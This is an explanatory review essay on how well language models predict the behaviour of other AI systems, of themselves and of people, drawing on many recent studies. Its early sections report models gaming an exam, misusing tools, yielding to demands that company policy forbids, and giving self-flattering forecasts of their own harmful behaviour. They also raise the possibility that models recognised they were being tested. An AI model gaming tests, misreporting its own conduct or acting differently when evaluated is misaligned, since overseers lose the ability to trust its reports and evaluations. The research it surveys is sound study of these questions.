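A generic picture might be all anyone needs if AI systems behaved alike. To estimate how far they do, Blandfort and Pawar calculate the share of a model's behaviour that is specific to it as

1 − (r/c)²,

where r is the correlation between the model's measured rates and the average rates of other models, and c is the noise ceiling. Suppose that r is 0.6 and c is 0.9. The average then accounts for (0.6/0.9)², or 44%, of the variation that a perfect predictor could explain, which leaves 56% specific to the model. Dividing by the ceiling keeps random measurement error from counting as personality.

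This calculation produced the 4% for knowledge and the 97% for company policy mentioned earlier. Other tests fell in between, such as gaming an exam (10%), misusing tools (62%) and demographic bias (76%). In the company-policy test, the model works as an airline's customer service agent while a customer demands something that the airline's policy forbids. Models differed so much in which demands they eventually gave in to that the average of the others did not help predict any one model's behavior.

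The 97% figure is less reliable than the 4% figure. The airline test has only seven conditions per model, and with so few points a correlation can be near zero by chance. The estimate also depends on which models are compared. It is an upper limit, because a better general theory of AI systems might explain some of what the average misses. Still, the ordering is a problem for anyone who has to negotiate with an AI agent.

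### Flattering answers

Models consistently predicted more favourable results for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the six tests where a high rate means harmful behaviour, models given only a description of the test estimated their own rate an average of 15 percentage points lower than the rate for AI agents in general (95% interval 11 to 19 points). The gap was 9 points when models could see the exact test items. On the knowledge test, where a higher rate is better, models estimated their own rate slightly higher.

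This seems to be partly because models tend to answer "Would you?" with a statement of policy, often exactly 0%, and a question about AI agents in general with an estimate of frequency. More detail can make the denial worse. In the exam test, the option worth the most points is one the model believes is wrong. Given a vague description, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted that it would choose that option 75% of the time. After a full explanation of what the test measured, it predicted 0%.

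So if the purchasing agent wants to know how often the supplier's AI goes back on provisional agreements, it should ask how often sales systems in that position do so. When models saw the exact items, their forecasts were too low by an average of 2 points for AI agents in general and 9 points for themselves. Asking about sales systems in general won't reveal anything peculiar to this supplier, but in these tests, asking models about themselves didn't reveal their peculiarities either.

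### Did the frontier models do better?

Blandfort and Pawar found no clear evidence that frontier models describe themselves better than smaller models do. On the four tests that allowed the comparison, the frontier models' self-descriptions scored 0.02 higher, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to +0.17. That range includes both a slight decline and a gain several times larger than the 0.04 that models averaged overall, so the result doesn't show that models have stopped improving.

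The study may also hide progress because the frontier models reasoned at a low setting or not at all, and some never misbehaved in certain tests, which left nothing to predict there. Those models may be well behaved, or they may have recognised that they were being tested. Stronger models have also appeared since. Where the frontier models did improve, the gains were not specific to predicting themselves, and their forecasts fitted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. That is a poor result for self-knowledge but mildly encouraging for predicting others, because a better general theory of AI assistants helps with any target that resembles one.

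### Recognising another model

A predictor must know which model it is dealing with before it can use what it knows about that model. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can identify another model from a single response. Nine models wrote maths solutions, computer code, news summaries, conversational replies, and answers to political and moral questions. An identifying model then chose the family of the model that wrote each response from GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral, or answered "cannot identify".

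Models did best with their own family. On the maths solutions, GPT models scored 0.37 at recognising GPT and close to zero on most other families. The measure is an F1 score, which combines the share of GPT's texts that they caught with the share of their "GPT" answers that were right. But two of the nine authors were GPT models, so with equal numbers of texts from each author, answering "GPT" every time would score about 0.36. The GPT models may have recognised almost nothing, and may just have assumed that text which looked normal to them came from their own family. Llama 3.3 made this mistake with a summary by Claude, attributing its concise and formal style to the Llama family. Claude models did show some real ability to tell families apart, scoring about 0.4 for both GPT and Claude.

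Familiarity seems to matter a great deal. When the author had come out before the identifier's training data ended, identifiers were right 33.8% of the time. For newer authors, the figure was 14.9%. Guessing among the five families would give 20%, and choosing at random among all six options would give 16.7%. So the first figure is better than chance but far from reliable, and the second is no better than guessing. (It can fall below chance because "cannot identify" is never the right answer, however sensible it may be.)

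Training data may not explain the whole difference. The older models that wrote the text may be easier to recognise than the newer ones. Identifiers with more recent training data also tend to be stronger, and Choi and colleagues found that models built for reasoning were somewhat better at recognising other model families.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet named the exact model between 0% and 26% of the time, even when the target was old enough to be in its training data. It never correctly named Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closely related model, but it placed Haiku in the right size range 75% of the time.

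### Knowledge that is always out of date

A language model's training data ends before its release, so the data doesn't cover how the model behaves in use or how its newest competitors behave. Of the models that Choi and colleagues list, Claude 3.5 Haiku was released three months after its training data ended, and Llama 3.3 a year after. The gap grows for as long as people keep using the model, while newer systems replace the ones it interacts with.

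Outdated information about AI systems can bias a model's predictions in a consistent direction. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models often changed their decisions when the wording changed, while a much stronger one mostly didn't. A purchasing agent whose training text describes the weaker kind might expect a refused offer to succeed once rephrased, and waste its remaining offers rewording them for a supplier's AI that is no longer so easily swayed. A web search could update the agent, as Choi and colleagues point out, if someone has published useful information about the newer system.

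### Using another model's name

A rough idea of another system can still be useful. In a second experiment, Choi and colleagues had one model write guidance to help another solve a maths problem. The writer was given either the solver's name or only the description "another agent". The experiment used four writers, six solvers and 100 fairly hard problems, with three runs of each combination. Naming the solver raised the accuracy of weaker solvers, such as Mistral 7B, by up to 10%. Strong solvers hardly benefited, and guidance from Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked about as well without the name.

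The writers gave weaker solvers more structured explanations, such as ones with bullet points. This wouldn't require much knowledge of Mistral 7B, since "7B" already shows that it is a small model. The experiment compared giving writers the solver's correct name with giving them no name, so it can't show whether they used knowledge of that particular solver or a general rule that small models need simple instructions. Giving writers the name of the wrong small model would help to distinguish these explanations. If the solver improved just as much, the writers were using the general rule.

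Most models also wrote answers that the judge preferred more often when they knew which model was judging, but DeepSeek did worse when it knew that it would be judging its own answers.

### Forecasting what other models can do

Predicting whether another model can do a task depends partly on knowing how hard the task is. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models whether they could answer questions in six areas, from general knowledge to scientific programming, and then had them try. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which ones were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said they could answer. When one model said it could answer a question and another said it couldn't, the confident one was barely more likely to do better, and that small advantage disappeared after Moran and Whiting adjusted for the models' overall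 ability.

Maths looked like an exception only because reasoning models worked out the answer while judging whether they could. A purchasing agent could also judge whether a problem is hard by trying to solve it, but its success would be weak evidence of whether a quite different system would find the problem hard.

Training doesn't seem to create much privileged access either. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict, from the question alone, whether a given model would answer correctly. The two were about equally accurate at predicting whether Llama would be correct, and also at predicting whether Qwen would be. Their accuracies in the main comparison were 77.6% and 78.2%. Llama answers 78.3% of such questions correctly, so always predicting "correct" would work about as well for Llama. Training on the past answers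 of many models helped more, which again suggests that a record of past answers is more useful than being the same system.

Models also tend to be overconfident about their own abilities. Every model tested in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) overestimated its success on a set of 1,140 programming tasks. If a model uses its estimate of its own ability to predict how a similar system will perform, it may overestimate that system too.

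Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) tested forecasts about other models more directly in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*. They collected 2,290 benchmark scores for GPT-4 or GPT-4o from 1,519 papers. They gave GPT-5 a description of each benchmark, without its name or results, and asked it to predict the score on a scale from 0 to 100. Its average error was 14.7 points on results from 2023 and 2024, and 14.8 on results from 2025, which came out after its training data ended. Always guessing the average score would have given errors of 21.4 and 23.0. GPT-5 also beat seven PhD students, who made 140 such forecasts with an average error of 19.6, compared with 21.7 for guessing the average score on the same cases.

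That is a useful level of skill, and memory of published results can't explain most of it. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o are unusually easy to predict because they are among the most discussed AI systems ever made. GPT-5's predictions might also have relied only on which benchmarks were hard for language models of that period. The experiment couldn't rule this out because it included no rival models, so it didn't test whether GPT-5 could predict where GPT-4 does unusually well or badly compared with them.

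### AI systems that are not assistants

Nearly all of these targets are chat assistants, trained on similar text and tuned to be helpful in similar ways. They are about as close to the language models predicting them as AI systems could be. There is much less evidence about other kinds of AI systems.

Some of the evidence comes from small machine-learning systems that sort comments, recognise dog breeds or estimate taxi fares. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five recent language models how a proposed change to such a system would affect its score. One change was to add a second classifier and average its predictions with the first's. After discarding failed runs, they had 269 changes with known results.

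Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It got the direction of the effect right 82% of the time, and its R² was 0.49. This R² is the square of the correlation (here 0.7), so unlike the forecasters' version it doesn't penalize predictions for being the wrong size. GPT-6 Astra reached 0.38, and the weakest model, Kimi K3, reached 0.13. Results varied a lot by task, with Opus 5.5 scoring 0.94 on the toxic-comment detector and 0.39 on the system for dog breeds. More reasoning helped the strongest models. Opus 5.5 rose from 0.35 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at its highest, which is one reason to suspect that Blandfort and Pawar's low settings understate what frontier models can do.

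Bansal and colleagues also report that all five models underestimated large changes. When a change improved the score by 2 units, Opus 5.5 had typically predicted about 1.2. But a forecaster that can't tell in advance which changes will be large should keep its predictions modest. When Opus 5.5 predicted an effect of 1 unit, the actual effect averaged about 0.8, calculated by dividing the R² of 0.49 by the fitted line's slope of 0.61. Someone using its forecasts should therefore shrink them slightly rather than enlarge them.

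These small systems classify things or estimate numbers, and don't pursue goals over a series of actions. *Mental Modelling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) is the closest test on agents that do. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, using rewards, and doesn't require any human text. Lu and colleagues recorded such agents in seven simulated tasks, including landing a spacecraft and moving a block with a robot arm. They then gave language models a short history of an agent's positions, actions and rewards, and asked them to predict its next action.

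In the simplest task, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley until it has enough speed to climb out. At each step the agent pushes left, pushes right or does nothing. The language models predicted its action correctly more than 75% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, because an agent that has just pushed right will probably do so again, and always predicting the previous action might score well too. Accuracy fell on harder tasks, such as swinging up a two-part pendulum or picking up a block with the robot arm.

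Some of the errors seem to come from applying human common sense where it doesn't fit. Near the top of the hill, the agent kept accelerating to the right, since that is how it finishes. The language models expected it to brake to avoid overshooting, as a careful driver would, but this agent had no reason to avoid overshooting. Showing the models more of the agent's history didn't correct the error. Lu and colleagues also suspected that the models assumed the agent would act optimally, but the difference they measured was small enough to be due to chance.

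GPT-4o was the best predictor in that experiment, so current models would probably do better. It is much less clear whether they would do well on agents whose behaviour has no counterpart in human text. If an algorithm trained by trial and error set the supplier's prices and a chatbot only wrote the emails, the purchasing agent might understand the chatbot well but know almost nothing about how the prices were set.

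Models tuned to behave oddly would be a useful middle case. Researchers could train an ordinary assistant to refuse every discount above 15%, or to give way only on the third request, while leaving its writing style alone. They could then count how many exchanges it takes before a predictor's forecasts stop assuming normal assistant behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar, Choi and colleagues, and Park and colleagues all drew their main results from models as their developers released them, so their experiments can't show how quickly a predictor would detect that a model that writes like an ordinary assistant behaves differently.

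## Do language models predict others by asking what they would do themselves?

A purchasing agent that knows almost nothing about the supplier's AI can still work out how it would answer the same offer itself. It needs no data about the supplier's habits, because it can already make choices of its own. If the agent is a language model, it can start a fresh conversation with the supplier's likely instructions and the hospital's email, and see what reply it writes.

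Predicting what others will do by asking what one would do oneself is self-simulation. It becomes projection when the predictor has no evidence that the target makes decisions the same way. This shortcut works well in some cases, but the evidence that language models rely on it is weaker than one might expect.

### Inferring a goal by running one's own policy

Roberta Raileanu and colleagues built an early version of the method in machine learning in 2018. Their agents played simple games in pairs, and each had a goal that the other couldn't see, such as a colour of coin to collect. Each agent had a policy π(a | s, g), the probability that it would take action a in situation s if it had goal g. To guess its partner's goal, an agent put itself in the partner's position and searched for the goal that would have made its own policy most likely to produce the partner's moves. In symbols, it looked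 for the g that maximises

Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ, g),

summed over the moves it had seen.

Suppose the partner takes two steps towards a blue coin. If the agent would take each step with probability 0.7 when collecting blue and 0.1 when collecting red, the two steps together have a probability of 0.49 if the partner wants blue and 0.01 if it wants red. The agent can be fairly sure its partner wants blue, even though nobody has taught it how other players move. Raileanu and colleagues found that using these guesses helped agents learn better strategies in both cooperative and competitive games.

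In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the agent assumes its partner has the same planner as it does and infers only the reward. This assumption is reasonable for two agents that learned the same game in much the same way. If the partner instead took long detours out of habit, the agent would have to attribute each detour to some goal, probably the wrong one.

### When one's own choice is evidence

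Psychologists have often treated projection as a bias. In 1977, Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House asked people to read short stories about everyday situations, choose between two options, and estimate how many others would choose each. In one story, a driver caught speeding gets a ticket that contains incorrect information, and can either pay the fine or contest it. People who would contest the ticket tend to give higher estimates of how many others would do the same than people who would pay. Ross and colleagues called this the false consensus effect.

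The two groups are estimating the same number, so they can't both be right. But the psychologist Robyn Dawes replied that they may both be reasoning well, because one's own choice is evidence about what people do. Suppose a driver has no idea what share θ of drivers would contest the ticket, and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The expected share is then 1/2. The driver now notices that they would contest it themselves. By Bayes' rule, each value of θ becomes more or less likely in proportion to θ, so the probability density changes from 1 to 2θ, and the expected share becomes

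∫₀¹ θ · 2θ dθ = 2/3.

A driver who would pay should expect 1/3 by the same reasoning, so a gap of 33 percentage points between the two groups does not prove bias.

The gap should shrink as other evidence comes in. After seeing k of n people contest the ticket, the driver should expect a share of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of people to contest it. If two of eight acquaintances would contest it, that gives 3/10, or 30%. Adding the driver's own choice to contest gives 4/11, or 36%. It is a mistake to count one's own choice as more than one case. People should therefore rely on it heavily when they have no other information, but give it little weight when they have a good record of others' choices.

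Dawes's calculation also requires the predictor and the target to come from the same population. Suppose the predictor thinks this has probability q, and that its own choice is no evidence about the target's if they come from different populations. The probability that the target makes the same choice is then q × 2/3 + (1 − q) × 1/2. This is 67% at q = 1, 55% at q = 0.3, and 50% at q = 0, where the predictor's own choice makes no difference. A language model has good reason to use a low q for a regulator and a lower one for an octopus.

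Copies of a single model, by contrast, usually agree, so the true share of copies that say "yes" to a question is probably close to 0% or 100%. A predictor can represent this with a prior proportional to θ^(−0.9)(1 − θ)^(−0.9), which puts most of its weight near the two ends. If the predictor then answers "yes" itself, the expected share rises from 50% to 92%.

### What chatbots say about their favourite animal

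Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Language Models Don't Accurately Describe How They Would Answer*, asked ChatGPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 for their favourite animal, ten times each in separate conversations. They said octopus in 37 of the 40 conversations, and Gemini chose a dolphin in the other three. A chatbot that assumed others shared its preference for octopuses would therefore usually have been right about these models, but it would usually be wrong about people, since octopuses seldom appear on lists of people's favourite animals.

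Even among chatbots, a model's own answer is a less reliable guide to what others will say than those figures suggest. Schwitzgebel mentions a wider test by Sean Harrington on 22 models, in which octopus was still the most common answer but at only 37%, followed by dolphin at 24% and dog at 12%.

The models also did badly at predicting themselves. Schwitzgebel began 12 new conversations by asking for their second-favourite animal, and they said octopus in 11. He then asked for their favourite, and they mostly chose a crow or one of its relatives. In the ten conversations where a model had named octopus second and another animal first, he asked whether it would have said octopus if he had started by asking for its favourite. Every model answered no or probably not. Grok and ChatGPT put the chance at or near 0%, although each had said octopus all ten times that he had started with that question.

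The models seem to have extended the preference they had just expressed, although a model could have got this right by answering the original question afresh. A purchasing agent could make the same mistake after twenty messages of arguing for a low price. Its prediction of what it would do as the seller may depend on that conversation, and a fresh copy given the seller's instructions might behave quite differently.

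### Testing models for false consensus

*People will agree what I think* (Choi, Hong and Kim, 2024) gave four of the 1977 stories to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 2 and Mixtral. Each model played 40 student characters. The usual comparison needs some participants who choose each option, but a model's characters often all chose the same one. For example, all 40 of GPT-4's characters contested the traffic ticket. The experimenters therefore told the models which option they had chosen and asked what percentage of the public would agree.

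Each model showed a false consensus effect in three of the four stories, generally a smaller one than people show. This suggests that a choice written into the prompt can sway a model's estimate of what others would do. It is weaker evidence that models project their own way of deciding, since the model hadn't made the choice. (The effect also appeared in a follow-up that used free choices where the answers were split.)

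The models may also have recognised the stories, and recognition can change a model's answers. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested the open model gpt-oss-120B on Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which several actors give the same wrong answer about the length of a line. The model never followed the actors when the prompt described a routine task, but it followed them 83.3% of the time when the prompt named the experiment, sometimes after stating the correct answer. Choi, Hong and Kim didn't name the effect they were testing, but a model trained on text about the 1977 study might still have recognised the purpose of their stories.

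Bose also ran a false consensus test and found the reverse of the human effect. A model stated a preference and estimated how many others shared it, and Bose compared the estimate with the share among repeated runs of the same model. The estimates were between 3.8 and 18.5 points too low. Bose attributes this to a flaw in the test, because the model gave the modest majorities one would expect among people, while the actual population was copies of itself. By Dawes's argument, a model that knew this should have given a much higher estimate. An easy follow-up would be to tell the model that the others are its copies and see whether its estimate rises.

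### Separating projection from a generic picture

If a chatbot predicts that another chatbot will say "octopus", it may be projecting its own answer, or it may have learned that chatbots often say "octopus". Telling these explanations apart requires predictors that behave differently from each other.

Suppose AI sales systems accept 60% of a certain kind of offer on average, but the supplier's AI accepts only 40%. Two purchasing agents, A and B, try to predict how often the supplier's AI accepts. A would accept 80% of these offers if it were the seller, and B would accept 30%.

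| Purchasing agent | Its own acceptance rate | Forecast from a generic picture | Forecast halfway between the class average and itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| B | 30% | 60% | 45% |

If both agents use a generic picture, their predictions are 20 points too high. If they instead predict from what they would do themselves, A's prediction is 30 points too high and B's is 5 points too high. B does better only because it happens to resemble the target.

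So the test for projection is whether a predictor's errors about a target lean toward the predictor's own behaviour, once the class average is accounted for. With forecasts for many kinds of offer, a researcher could fit

forecast = a + b × (class average) + c × (target's rate) + d × (predictor's own rate).

Here b measures reliance on the class, c measures knowledge of the particular target, and d measures projection. If the equation left out the class average, two similar chatbots could appear to project onto each other merely because they make the same predictions about chatbots in general.

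A positive d would still leave some doubt about projection, because a predictor's behaviour and its beliefs about others may come from the same training text. Researchers could check this by training agent A to refuse more offers without showing it anything new about other sales systems. If its forecasts for those systems also fell, that would be good evidence of projection.

No study seems to have run this test in full. The nearest evidence comes from Blandfort and Pawar, who found that models' forecasts of their own behaviour correlated with that behaviour at only 0.12 after accounting for the average of the other models. If the models were consulting their own tendencies, their forecasts should have reflected those tendencies more clearly. This again suggests that they rely on a generic picture, though a direct test on forecasts about named targets could change that conclusion.

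### Can models predict their own choices?

Self-simulation works only if the predictor correctly predicts its own choice. A model can do this slowly, by writing the reply it would give. It would need privileged access to know its reply without writing it, and to know it better than an outsider with the same information.

In 2024, Binder and colleagues reported evidence that a language model can have information about its own behaviour that other models lack. They trained one model to answer questions about how it would respond to hypothetical prompts, and trained a second model to predict the first one's responses. The first model predicted itself better than the second did. When the researchers changed its behaviour, its self-predictions changed accordingly. The method worked on simple tasks but failed on more complex ones and on tasks unlike those in training.

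Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes an objection to the conclusion that the first model was introspecting. Models are better at predicting models that resemble them, and a model resembles itself most of all, so its advantage at predicting itself might just be the extreme case of this pattern. In line with this, *Language Models Fail to Introspect* (2025) tested 21 open models and found no self-knowledge beyond what a nearly identical model would have. Lindsey still thinks that models predict themselves better, because they have access to their own learned concepts, but doesn't think these experiments show that a model is aware of how it processes anything.

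If the objection is right and self-prediction works because the predictor is similar to its target, a model should also be able to predict closely related models. Its predictions should become less accurate as the targets become less similar.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tests models with nine kinds of question about their own behaviour, such as whether an edit to a prompt would change their answer. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that adding a short piece of misleading text to one arithmetic problem would make no difference, but it changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten.

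When asked how likely it was to use certain built-in functions in a piece of code, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated 92%, reasoning that one of them was the "idiomatic and most common choice". It used one in only one of five attempts. The model seems to have predicted its own behavior from what it knew about programmers in general, which is close to the opposite of projection.

Zeng and colleagues then trained smaller models on such questions and had them predict each other. Qwen3-8B could predict Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour better than Llama itself could. When Qwen3-8B was paired with gpt-oss-20B, models had an advantage at predicting themselves on one task, which asked how often an edit would change an answer. But this advantage was not consistent, and a predictor's general ability seemed to matter at least as much as whether it was predicting itself.

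Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, asked models to predict where their own reasoning would vary. If a model forecasts the same basketball game nine times, some of the forecasts will disagree about facts that could change the conclusion, which the study calls cruxes. Before a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, the model named free-throw shooting as a likely crux. Its forecasts actually differed about, for example, whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. The model had read all the scouting reports that the forecasts used, but the predicted and actual cruxes for that game overlapped less than if the same cruxes had been shuffled randomly between the two lists. Models were at best marginally better at predicting their own cruxes than another model's.

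### Explaining a choice after making it

A more favourable result comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. A model first judged a case, for example whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. A second model then tried to predict how the first would judge a similar patient who differed in one or two details, such as age. It did this once without the explanation and once with it. Mayne and colleagues scored each explanation by the share of possible improvement it delivered,

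(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for example, the explanation has removed 6 of the 20 errors in every 100 predictions, for a score of 30%.

They then replaced the model's explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but came from another company or family. The model's own explanations scored higher in all five families they tested, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the Qwen 3 models, their own explanations scored 34.2% and the other models' scored 31.2%. If a predictor made 20 errors in 100 predictions without explanations, the model's own explanations would remove about 6.8 of them and the other models' about 6.2.

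This is consistent evidence of a small advantage, but it doesn't rule out the objection about similarity. Every outside explanation came from a model in a different family, so a closely related model might have explained the choices just as well. Some models could also draw on their own written reasoning, which the outside models hadn't seen. The Gemma 3 models, which don't produce such reasoning, still had an advantage, but it was the smallest of the five.

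A model's explanation can also be misleading. GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight into four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve into the men. Across the models tested, about 5% to 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer.

The differences between these tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. Binder and colleagues trained models to report a simple property of a single response. Zeng and colleagues often asked a model to compare two responses without seeing either. In the experiment by Mayne and colleagues, one model made and explained a decision, and another model made the predictions. A purchasing agent that predicts a supplier's response by guessing how it would respond itself is closest to the task Zeng and colleagues used, where the evidence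 for privileged access is weakest. The agent would do better to write out its response as the supplier than to guess it.

### Tracking what oneself and others know

Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, found that models that had to answer without written reasoning were worse at judging their own knowledge than other people's. If models understood others by imagining themselves in their place, we would expect them to judge their own knowledge at least as well.

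The test was a text-based game for two teams of two. The players watch objects go in and out of containers, but they sometimes leave the room. At the end of a round, one player has to say what is in a certain container, and a correct answer earns a point. Before that, the model can tell another player what a container holds or ask another player about it, either of which loses half a point, or it can do nothing and lose no points. If its teammate must answer but missed a swap while outside, the model should tell the teammate. If the model must answer and left the room while others stayed, it should ask.

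Ackerman tested 28 models and ten people. Without written reasoning, recent models matched people on tasks about others' knowledge, but no model did much better than chance at recognising that it might lack information itself. In a follow-up, some of the more successful models chose correctly 89.3% of the time when the answer depended on a teammate's knowledge and 53.2% when it depended on their own. Always giving the same response would score 50%. When the game listed what each player knew, the 53.2% rose to 91.9%, so the models could work out what to do once they had that information. With written reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect on both kinds of task.

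This counts against the idea that models work out what others know by consulting their own knowledge, but the two tasks also differ in what the text includes. The text describes a swap that a teammate misses, but it leaves out anything that happens to the containers while the model's own character is outside, so the model has to consider that something may have changed. It may have trouble with unmentioned events rather than with reasoning about itself. Giving it a teammate whose view of the room was equally incomplete would help to separate these explanations.

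Language models' internal activity also suggests that they can represent another's perspective separately from their own. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), cited by Ackerman, trained simple classifiers on this activity as the models processed stories. The classifiers could identify what a character believed separately from what was true from the model's own viewpoint. A model with both representations doesn't have to assume that everyone has the same information it does.

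## Do language models expect others to be more rational than they are?

A predictor can work out what the target ought to do instead of what it would do itself. The purchasing agent can predict whether the human buyer will join the bulk order by calculating whether joining saves money and assuming that the buyer will reach the same answer. This often works, but it fails when the buyer is tired, wary of new suppliers or bad at arithmetic.

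Gambles and number games are good tests for this error because researchers can calculate the rational choice exactly and compare it with what people do.

### Predicting people's gambles

Suppose machine A always pays $30, while machine B has an 80% chance of paying $40 and otherwise pays nothing. B's expected value, meaning its average payout over many plays, is 0.8 × $40, or $32, so someone who maximises expected value picks B. But people tend to avoid risk when a gain is likely, and many would take the $30. They tend to seek risk when a gain is unlikely, and many would choose a 5% chance of $50 over a certain $3, although that gamble is worth only $2.50 on average. A predictor therefore can't correct its forecasts just by assuming that everyone is cautious.

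*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) used 9,831 problems of this kind, each answered by at least 15 people. Five models from 2024 predicted which machine a person would choose, answering either immediately or after reasoning step by step.

| Source of the choices | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with expected value |
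|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, immediate answer | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, after reasoning | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o, immediate answer | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, after reasoning | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| People | – | 0.48 |

The error figures that Liu and colleagues report alongside the last column imply that most people chose the machine with the lower expected value in about 26% of problems. GPT-4o, after reasoning, predicted this in only about 3%.

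Reasoning made GPT-4o better at predicting which machine people would favour, but it was still poor at predicting how many would favour it. Its mean squared error against the real shares was 0.16, the same as the squared error from forecasting 100% for a machine that 60% of people choose. Always guessing the average share would give an error of only about 0.05, since the published figures imply that the real shares had a standard deviation of roughly 0.22. This comparison is harsh because an answer of "A" or "B" can't express a 60–40 split. But when Liu and colleagues asked for percentages, GPT-4 Turbo's error after reasoning was still 0.12, and its answers still had a correlation of 0.85 with expected value.

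Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to GPT-4 Turbo's immediate forecasts. The best fit was a mixture in which people are usually close to rational but sometimes ignore the probabilities altogether, so the immediate answers didn't come from a better theory of people.

The wording of the task may have caused part of the effect. The prompt described the person as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received". A model that took this literally would calculate expected values, and the experiment can't show what it would have assumed about the person's goal if the prompt hadn't stated one.

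GPT-4o could model a less calculating decision-maker, though. When Liu and colleagues asked it to predict a monkey's choices, the correlation between its reasoned predictions and expected value fell from about 0.97 to 0.87. These predictions also correlated more strongly with real people's choices (0.63) than its predictions for people did (0.53 to 0.55).

### Inferring what people want

The same assumption is more useful in reverse, for inferring what someone wants from their choices. Suppose a black sweet is worth either 1 or 4 to a child, with equal probability, and every other sweet is worth 1. The child takes a bag with one black sweet over a bag with two others. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, a child would make this choice 27% of the time if the black sweet were worth 1 to them, and 88% of the time if it were worth 4. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the child values it at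 4 rises from 50% to 0.88/(0.88 + 0.27), or about 77%. The probability would have stayed at 50% if there had been only one bag to take.

In 2017, the psychologist Alan Jern and colleagues had people rank 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular item. People's rankings correlated at 0.98 with those of a model that assumes the chooser is rational. Liu and colleagues gave language models the same choices in pairs. When GPT-4o reasoned before answering, its rankings correlated with people's at 0.97 when the items were sweets and 0.87 when they were electric shocks.

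GPT-4o interpreted other people's choices much as people do, although it predicted those choices badly. Liu and colleagues point out that human judges may be misled by an over-rational simulation of a person because they also expect people to be more rational than they are. They cite a 2006 study in which people predicted that others' gambles would be closer to expected value than their own. But Liu and colleagues didn't ask people to predict the choices in the gambles used in their own study, so their results can't show whether the models were more biased than human predictors.

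### What newer models choose for themselves

Much of the evidence on newer models concerns their own choices. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 gambled 99% of the time when the gamble had the higher expected value and 3% when it had the lower. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed expected value less closely, gambling 84% and 11% of the time. When the two options had equal expected value, the models gambled only 28% and 32% of the time, respectively, which looks like human caution.

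*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that step-by-step thinking moves models' choices closer to maximizing expected value. With thinking on, the small model Qwen3-4B switched sharply from a sure payment to a gamble as soon as the gamble was worth more. It still wasn't fully rational, since it strongly preferred a known 50% chance to an unknown one of equal value.

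In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found a different trend. One of their questions, from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, has two versions. In the first, someone is given $1,000 and then chooses between another $500 and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the second, they are given $2,000 and then choose between losing $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both versions, the choice is between ending up with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain amount in the first version and gamble in the second.

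Choosing consistently across the two versions is a stronger test of rationality than maximizing expected value. Someone who always prefers the certain $1,500 may just value each extra dollar less than the last, which standard theory counts as rational, but changing preference between the two versions is inconsistent.

On six questions about preferences like these, more advanced models gave more human-like answers. Claude 2 gave one human-like answer and Claude 3 Opus gave four. On ten questions about judging evidence and probability, more advanced models were more rational. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two correctly and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten. The paper is from January 2026, but its models are from 2023 and 2024, so it doesn't show that current models are becoming more human in their preferences. Some of its questions are also well known, so a model may repeat the answer people usually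 give.

Language models readily copy human choices. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) invented two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 that people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. The models then tended to favour Tenits in their own choices, even though preferring 12 to 11 is no evidence that people like Tenits more. The models also became more averse to losses after reading research that reported strong loss aversion, even though the research described it as a bias.

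These results don't directly show what newer models expect of other people. In the study by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o's choices for itself had a correlation of 0.93 with expected value, and its forecasts of people's choices had a correlation of 0.94. GPT-4o could produce this result by projecting its own way of choosing onto people, or by calculating expected value regardless of who is choosing. Researchers could learn more by giving current models the prediction task without the sentence about maximising dollars.

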